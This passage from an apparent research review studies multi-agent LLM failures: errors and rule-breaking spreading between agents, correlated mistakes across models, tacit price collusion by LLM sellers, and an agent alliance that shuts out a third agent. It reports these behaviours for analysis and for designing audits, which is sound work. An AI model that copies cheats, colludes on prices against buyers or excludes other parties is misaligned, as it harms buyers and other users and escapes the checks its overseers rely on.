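where δ is the chance of dropping the error in a round, β is the chance that one sender passes it on, and the product runs over the agents that *i* reads. The formula assumes that exposures act independently, so it describes simple contagion. Xie and colleagues fitted it to four arrangements of agents, with typical errors of about three to seven percentage points.

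This close fit is weaker evidence for independent exposures than it appears, because the researchers fitted β separately for each arrangement. β was 0.92 in a layered chain, 0.67 in a star around one hub, and 0.37 in a decentralised mesh. At 0.37, three senders that all rely on the error have a 75% chance of converting an agent, while at 0.92 they would almost always convert it. Each message may have less influence when agents read many, as in the contact-matched experiment, or the arrangements may differ in other ways. A harder test of independence would be to estimate β in the chain and use it to predict the mesh.

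Xie and colleagues also derive a warning sign, which is that a rare error initially grows if βρ > δ. Here ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links. If every agent has the same number of senders, ρ equals that number. In a strictly one-way chain, ρ is zero, so the condition predicts no growth even though an error can still reach the last agent. The condition is therefore useful only for networks with loops. The researchers also tested six common agent frameworks by planting an outdated notice in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six, every agent ended up relying on the notice, and reviewer roles did not reliably stop it from spreading.

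*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies a similar account to rule-breaking. It separates accidental mutation, in which an agent breaks a rule unprompted, from contagion and recovery. This helps distinguish Vaid's first-round cheats from the later copies. However, the paper counts any adoption after exposure as contagion, so it does not distinguish copying from reinforcement.

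### Errors that agents share without meeting

Agents that never communicate can still fail together. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.679 between the errors of agents that used the same model and answered separately. The number of independent forecasters that *N* such agents are worth is

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

where ρ is now the correlation between their errors. Ten agents are therefore worth about 1.4. A market of ten honest agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% of a single agent. All ten were right together or wrong together more often than independent errors would produce, which an observer could easily mistake for conformity.

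Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs achieved less than half of the improvement that independent failures would allow. If each program failed 10% of the time, for example, the vote would fail about 0.9% of the time if failures were independent, but more than 5% of the time with less than half of that improvement.

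Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose models that fail differently. They compared all 703 pairs of 38 models on ten benchmarks. Their score for shared wrong answers is zero if two models agree no more than expected from their error rates and from how often other models choose each wrong answer.

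Tieman and Markou measured how different two models are by compressing their answers to unrelated open-ended questions. If two answers each compress to 100 bytes and the pair compresses to 130, they have much in common, and the distance is (130 − 100)/100 = 0.3. They adjusted for how often each character appears so that the measure reflects patterns in the text. The average score for shared wrong answers was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar. When pairs were compared only by how much their answers differed in meaning, the scores were almost the same (0.141 and 0.139). An operator could use the compression measure to pick reviewers, although even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance predicts.

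All such comparisons depend on the baseline. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement we expect from independent models, and on which models and questions we include. For example, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, where the error is the forecast minus the outcome. Because the same outcome is subtracted from every model's forecast, the errors can correlate even if the forecasts are independent. Two forecasters who guess independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, would have errors that correlate at 0.86 if half of the answers are yes. The reported correlations therefore have to be compared with a baseline well above zero before they can show that the models share mistakes.

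### What a pairwise audit would catch

Evidence suggests that rule-breaking can spread widely through simple copying, so an audit that shows each agent one example of accepted cheating would detect most of the risk in Vaid's setting. The audit needs to include the platform's labels and instructions, because these affect how readily agents cheat. Pair tests are less reliable for false claims. Some current models can appear to resist one colleague but yield to a second, as GPT-6 Sol did in the word-choice experiment.

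Pair tests are more informative when they measure how far each colleague moves an agent, not only whether the agent gives way. *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades* (Harris and Topaz, 2026) shows how to use such measurements in a model of human institutions. In the model, people join in harmful conduct once the pressure on them reaches a threshold, and their peers' influences add up. No group of *k* wrongdoers can start a cascade if, for every member of the institution, the *k* strongest peer influences add up to less than the further pressure needed to reach that member's threshold.

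Suppose an agent can withstand a pressure of 4, and three colleagues exert pressures of 3, 2 and 1. No colleague can move the agent alone, but the two strongest can, because together they exert 5. If a tester pairs the agent with each colleague in turn and records only whether it gives way, all three colleagues will seem harmless. Measuring the pressures in the same tests would let the tester predict the failure. With language models, a tester could use shifts in log-odds as the pressures, but would still need to test some combinations to check that the shifts add up.

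| Failure | What pair tests reveal | What else to test |
|---|---|---|
| An agent copies a cheat | Most of the risk, if one example is persuasive | The same cheat with each label and instruction that the platform uses |
| An error passes down a pipeline | The risk at each handoff, if agents read only the previous output | Two earlier outputs with the same error, if agents can read the full history |
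| Several agents win over one that resists each of them | The risk only if the tester measures each agent's influence and the influences add up | Several agents at once, with honest peers or neutral text in the empty places |
| A wrong majority outvotes honest agents | Whether the honest agents change their answers, but not whether they lose the vote | The voting rule, using the agents' measured errors |
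| Agents make the same mistake independently | Very little, because no agent influences another | Every agent alone on the same questions, with a stated baseline for chance agreement |
| Honest failures lead an agent to cheat | Nothing, if the tester shows only examples of cheating | One, two and six honest teammates who fail the task |

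## Judging the evidence on collusion and group dilemmas

Suppose three sellers offer the same product, buyers always choose the lowest price, and the sellers could earn a total of 12 per round by charging the price a monopolist would choose. If all three charge that price, each earns 4. If one charges slightly less, it earns nearly all 12 and the other two earn nothing. Each seller therefore has an incentive to undercut the shared price, unlike agents in the naming game, who gain by following the convention.

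Seller A's profit from keeping the high price is 4*bc*, where *b* is 1 if seller B also keeps it and 0 if B undercuts, and *c* is defined the same way for seller C. The market's rules therefore make the interaction joint, since B's keeping the high price adds 4 to A's profit only if C keeps it too. No study of two sellers can include this dependence, because it requires a third seller.

The market's rules determine how profits depend on the group, but not how agents respond to the group. Suppose trials with one rival show that an agent always matches the rival's last price. With two rivals charging 2.00 and 1.60, the agent might match the lower price and charge 1.60, or match the average and charge 1.80. Two-seller trials cannot distinguish these two responses. The rivals' influences add if the agent matches the average, but if it matches the lower price, the effect of one rival's price cut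 depends on what the other charges.

### How patient the sellers must be

In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high without any agreement because each expects the others to punish undercutting. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, work out how much weight sellers must place on future profit for this to last. Let π be the sellers' total profit per round at the high price, *n* the number of sellers, and δ the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. A seller that always keeps the high price expects

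π/*n* + δπ/*n* + δ²π/*n* + … = π / [*n*(1 − δ)]

A seller that undercuts earns π once and then nothing, because the others respond by selling at cost for ever. Keeping the high price is at least as profitable if 1/[*n*(1 − δ)] ≥ 1, or

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

The required weight, δ, is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. Each added seller reduces everyone's share of the collusive profit but not the reward for undercutting. If δ is 0.6 and the total profit is 12, continuing to collude is worth 6/0.4 = 15 to each of two sellers, more than the 12 from undercutting. With three sellers, it is worth only 4/0.4 = 10, less than the 12 from undercutting. A trial with two agents could therefore overstate the risk of collusion in a larger market.

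The condition assumes that no new seller enters and that existing sellers have the same costs, split the market equally, notice any undercutting before the next round and can each supply every buyer. Ivaldi and colleagues add that theory shows which outcomes are possible but doesn't predict which ones sellers will reach. Settling on a common price without talking also gets harder as the number of sellers grows.

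For software that changes prices often, settling on a price may be the bigger obstacle. At an interest rate of 5% a year, profit an hour from now is worth about 0.999994 times as much as the same profit now. Sellers that reprice hourly and discount at this rate could meet the condition in a market of about 180,000 sellers.

### Pricing experiments with more than two sellers

Most experiments on algorithmic collusion use two sellers, and the early ones used algorithms that learn prices by trial and error. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that such algorithms still colluded when the number of sellers changed. A review, *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), describes other work in which profits fell quickly as firms were added but stayed slightly above the competitive level even with ten firms.

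Many of these studies use a profit index that is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the profit a monopolist would earn. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) applied it to a newer kind of learning algorithm in 100 simulated markets with two sellers and 100 with three. The average index was about 0.30 with two sellers and 0.25 with three.

Frick also forced one seller in the two-seller markets to undercut the other for a round, to test whether punishment supported the high prices. Undercutting was unprofitable in 36% of tests. In the rest it was profitable, but typically by only hundredths of a percent. Some of the high prices may therefore come from incomplete learning rather than the threat of punishment.

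Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, mixed trained algorithms with people in markets where the lowest price won. With two sellers, replacing people with algorithms raised prices or left them unchanged. With three sellers, a single algorithm made the market more competitive than an all-human market, but adding more algorithms could raise prices again. When the people were inexperienced, prices could exceed those in all-human markets.

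The effect of adding an algorithm therefore changed direction depending on who the other sellers were. Measuring prices on a different scale cannot remove this reversal, and the two-seller markets did not show it. The reversal is the clearest sign of a group effect in these pricing studies, although it depends partly on how people react to algorithms.

Experiments with language models have given conflicting results on how adding a third seller affects collusion. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) ran 300-round markets in which copies of one model set all the prices. The table gives the profit index for the eight models they tested with both two and three sellers. A negative value means the sellers earned less than they would have under normal competition.

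| Model | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | −0.68 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | −0.59 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 |

When a third seller joined, the index fell by about half or more for all four models that had earned more than the competitive profit in pairs. The individual figures are imprecise because each model had only six runs with three sellers. In the three runs where Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a prompt about profit alone, the index had a mean of 0.41 and a standard deviation of 0.69. The index also averages over all 300 rounds, so sellers that take longer to reach a high price score lower even if they end at the same price.

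Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that prices rose when the number of sellers increased from two to three, then fell with a fourth and a fifth. They used copies of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and ran each market size ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds. A run ended early if all prices stayed within 5% of the lowest for 100 rounds in a row. Runs met this condition after an average of 195 rounds with two sellers, 208 with three and 542 with four, but never with five.

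Keppo and colleagues' price comparison is flawed because it measures every market against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, even though the competitive price falls as sellers are added. Lee and Park use the same demand formula and give 1.37 for three sellers. The formula gives 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. The table shows the markups recalculated with these prices, and the profit index that would result if every seller charged the average price.

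| Sellers | Average price | Published markup | Recalculated markup | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% | 0.91 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% | 0.36 |

Collusion still weakens as sellers are added beyond the third, but much less than the published markups suggest. Five sellers kept about a third of the extra profit available to a monopolist. This may be an underestimate, because the price reported for five sellers is the lowest that any of them charged in the last round. That they failed the 5% rule is also weak evidence of competition, since five prices are less likely than two to stay that close together.

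The decline probably happened because five agents found it harder to settle on a common price. Impatience does not explain it, because the prompt told the agents to give future profit a weight of 0.95, and the weight needed to sustain collusion in this market is only about 0.39 for two sellers and 0.62 for five. These thresholds are lower than they would be if undercutting won every buyer. Three agents settled on 2.00, which is exactly the monopoly price for three sellers. But 2.00 is also a round number, so they may have found it without working out what a monopolist would charge.

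*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* tested three sellers who could message each other. Each unit cost 10, the lowest price won, and each run lasted ten rounds. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices drifted upwards or the winning price stayed at 15 or more. This happened in one of five runs with a basic prompt, in none with advice to value long-term returns, and in three when the sellers also had a patient, reward-seeking persona. With only five runs per prompt, these differences could be due to chance. The study did not test two sellers, so the effect of adding a third can't be determined from its results.

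In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026), firms choose how much to produce, and total output sets a single price. Language models kept output below the competitive level, and the price sometimes reached about twice the competitive one. In a market of five unequal firms, the medium-sized and large firms held back output, while the small ones produced about as much as under competition or more. All five profited from the higher price. When the few largest firms were made to respond optimally to the previous round, the price returned to the competitive level. So a subset of sellers can keep the price high for everyone, an effect that could not be seen in a market of two equal sellers.

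New experiments still often use pairs. In a pilot for *Sticky Collusion* (2026), two GPT-6-Luna sellers colluded in three of five markets. The researchers then ran each colluding market for ten more rounds under three conditions. Of the 30 rounds in each condition, both sellers stayed within the collusive price range in all 30 when neither was replaced, in nine when a fresh agent replaced one, and in one when fresh agents replaced both. The fresh agents opened above the monopoly price, so replacement ended the collusion without restoring competition. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) goes beyond pairs, with four-seller markets that mix language models.

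### An alliance that needs someone to exclude

*Emergent Risks* also describes an alliance that could not arise with only two agents. Agents A, B and C share one processor, and each has a six-hour job followed by a four-hour job. The three need 30 hours in total, but only 20 are available at the low price. Each agent can afford its first job at the low price and earns a bonus for finishing it, but even with the bonus it cannot afford the second job at the high price. An agent that has just finished a job may move one other agent to the front of the queue.

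When this favour was free, A and C tended to help each other. They ran their jobs in the order A, C, A, C, which used exactly 6 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 20 hours, and B could not finish. A never moved B forward in six trials. In some logs, A described C as an ally, and in others A said it wanted to disrupt its competitors at no cost to itself. When the favour cost $80, the alliance broke up after A finished both its jobs.

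If a tester removed any one agent, the other two would need exactly the 20 hours available, so both could finish without excluding anyone. The conflict exists only because of the third agent. But the harm is less clear than the label "monopolisation" suggests. If the agents took turns, their first jobs would use 18 hours, leaving too few for a second job, and nobody would finish both. With the alliance, two agents finished both jobs, at B's expense.

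### Public goods and shared resources with many agents

Sellers that collude to keep prices high are tempted to stop cooperating, as are agents that should contribute to a public good. Collusion harms buyers while contributing benefits the group, so if cooperation becomes harder in large groups, buyers gain but shared resources suffer.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They asked each model to write a strategy that was either selfish or good for the group, and then to turn it into a program. The programs played 20 rounds in groups of up to 256. They could see how many players had cooperated in the previous round, but not which ones, and could not communicate. There were three games:

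- **Public goods.** A contribution costs the player 1 and returns 2 to the group, split equally.
- **Collective risk.** Everyone receives 2 if at least half of the group contributes.
- **Common resource.** Players harvest a stock that regrows, and heavy harvesting can destroy it.

The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with a model and a selfish or collective instruction. Users tended to copy the model and instruction of others with higher payoffs. The table gives the results after 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare is 0% at the game's lowest possible total payoff and 100% at its highest.

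| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Users with collective instructions, groups of 4 | Users with collective instructions, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The fall in welfare does not by itself show a group effect. In groups of 64, welfare was lowest in the public goods game, where each contribution adds the same amount to everyone's payoff whatever the others do. A contributor gets back 0.50 of every 1 it contributes in a group of four, but only 0.03 in a group of 64, so an agent gains more by being selfish in the larger group. Willis and colleagues also point out that small groups sometimes contain only cooperative agents, which then do well and are imitated. If half of all users choose collective instructions, one in 16 groups of four will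 be entirely cooperative, but practically no groups of 64 will be.

The collective-risk game does have a joint payoff. In a group of four, two contributions produce the benefit and one alone does nothing. In a group of two, one contribution would be enough, so testing agents in pairs would remove the need for joint action. In the common-resource game, the effects of several players' restraint overlap. If the stock is full, 34% remains for the next round when one of four players holds back, 63% when two do, 84% when three do and 100% when all four do.

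The models also differed when each played only against its own strategies. In the public goods game, Gemini maintained good welfare even with selfish instructions, while groups of selfish GPT strategies came close to the worst possible outcome. In the collective-risk game, Claude needed about 40% of players to have collective instructions for a good result, compared with 45% for GPT and 50% for Gemini.

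In the common resource game, Gemini did well in groups of four with any mix of instructions. In groups of 64, it achieved only 50% of the possible welfare even when every player had collective instructions, while Claude and GPT still did well. A developer who tested only groups of four could choose the model that performs worst in large groups.

These strategies were fixed programs, written with low reasoning effort by small models. Agents that could negotiate, build reputations or revise their strategies might do better.

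### What tests on pairs miss

Collusion can arise between two agents, so it does not depend on group effects. Pair tests can still mislead about larger groups. Willis and colleagues compared the programs in the public goods game with simple reference rules. Gemini's collective strategies were closest to "contribute if all three others did last round", while Claude's and GPT's were closer to "contribute if at least one did". With one opponent, both rules become "contribute if the other did", so a pair test could not distinguish them.

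Pair tests can also miss coalitions that are stable only with a third member. An example is the five-player public goods game when no one outside the coalition contributes. A player that keeps its money gets 1, and each contribution adds 0.4 to everyone's payoff.

| Contributors | Payoff to each contributor | Payoff to one that stops, in that round | Weight on the future needed to hold the coalition |
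|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | None is enough |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.38 |

The last column assumes that if one member stops contributing, the others stop forever and everyone gets 1. Two contributors would each do better if neither contributed, so no pair has a reason to cooperate, but three patient players do. The effects of contributions on payoffs add up, so a tester who had measured each contribution's effect in the five-player game could predict this difference between pairs and trios without assuming a group effect.

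This seems to contradict the 1 − 1/*n* condition, under which more members make collusion harder. But in the five-player game, outsiders join the coalition while the population stays the same size, whereas in the pricing formula, each new member is also a new competitor who takes a share of the profit. Most of the pricing experiments support the formula's direction, so it is reasonable to expect less collusion in markets with more sellers, though this is only a tendency and the three DeepSeek sellers are an exception.

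Comparing prices two sellers at a time can also miss a joint pattern. Lee and Park tested whether each seller's past prices helped predict each other seller's next price. With three GPT-5 sellers, they found all six possible predictive links in five of six runs. In a representative run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model with the highest profit index, they found only one. Such a test can detect little once sellers have settled on a constant price. It could also miss a seller that responds only to a combination of its rivals' prices, as in the parity example.

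Frick used forced undercutting with two sellers. A tester would learn more with three sellers, A, B and C, by making B and C undercut by the same amount, first separately and then together. If A follows the average price, it will move twice as far when both undercut as when only one does. If A matches the lowest price, it will move the same distance in either case.
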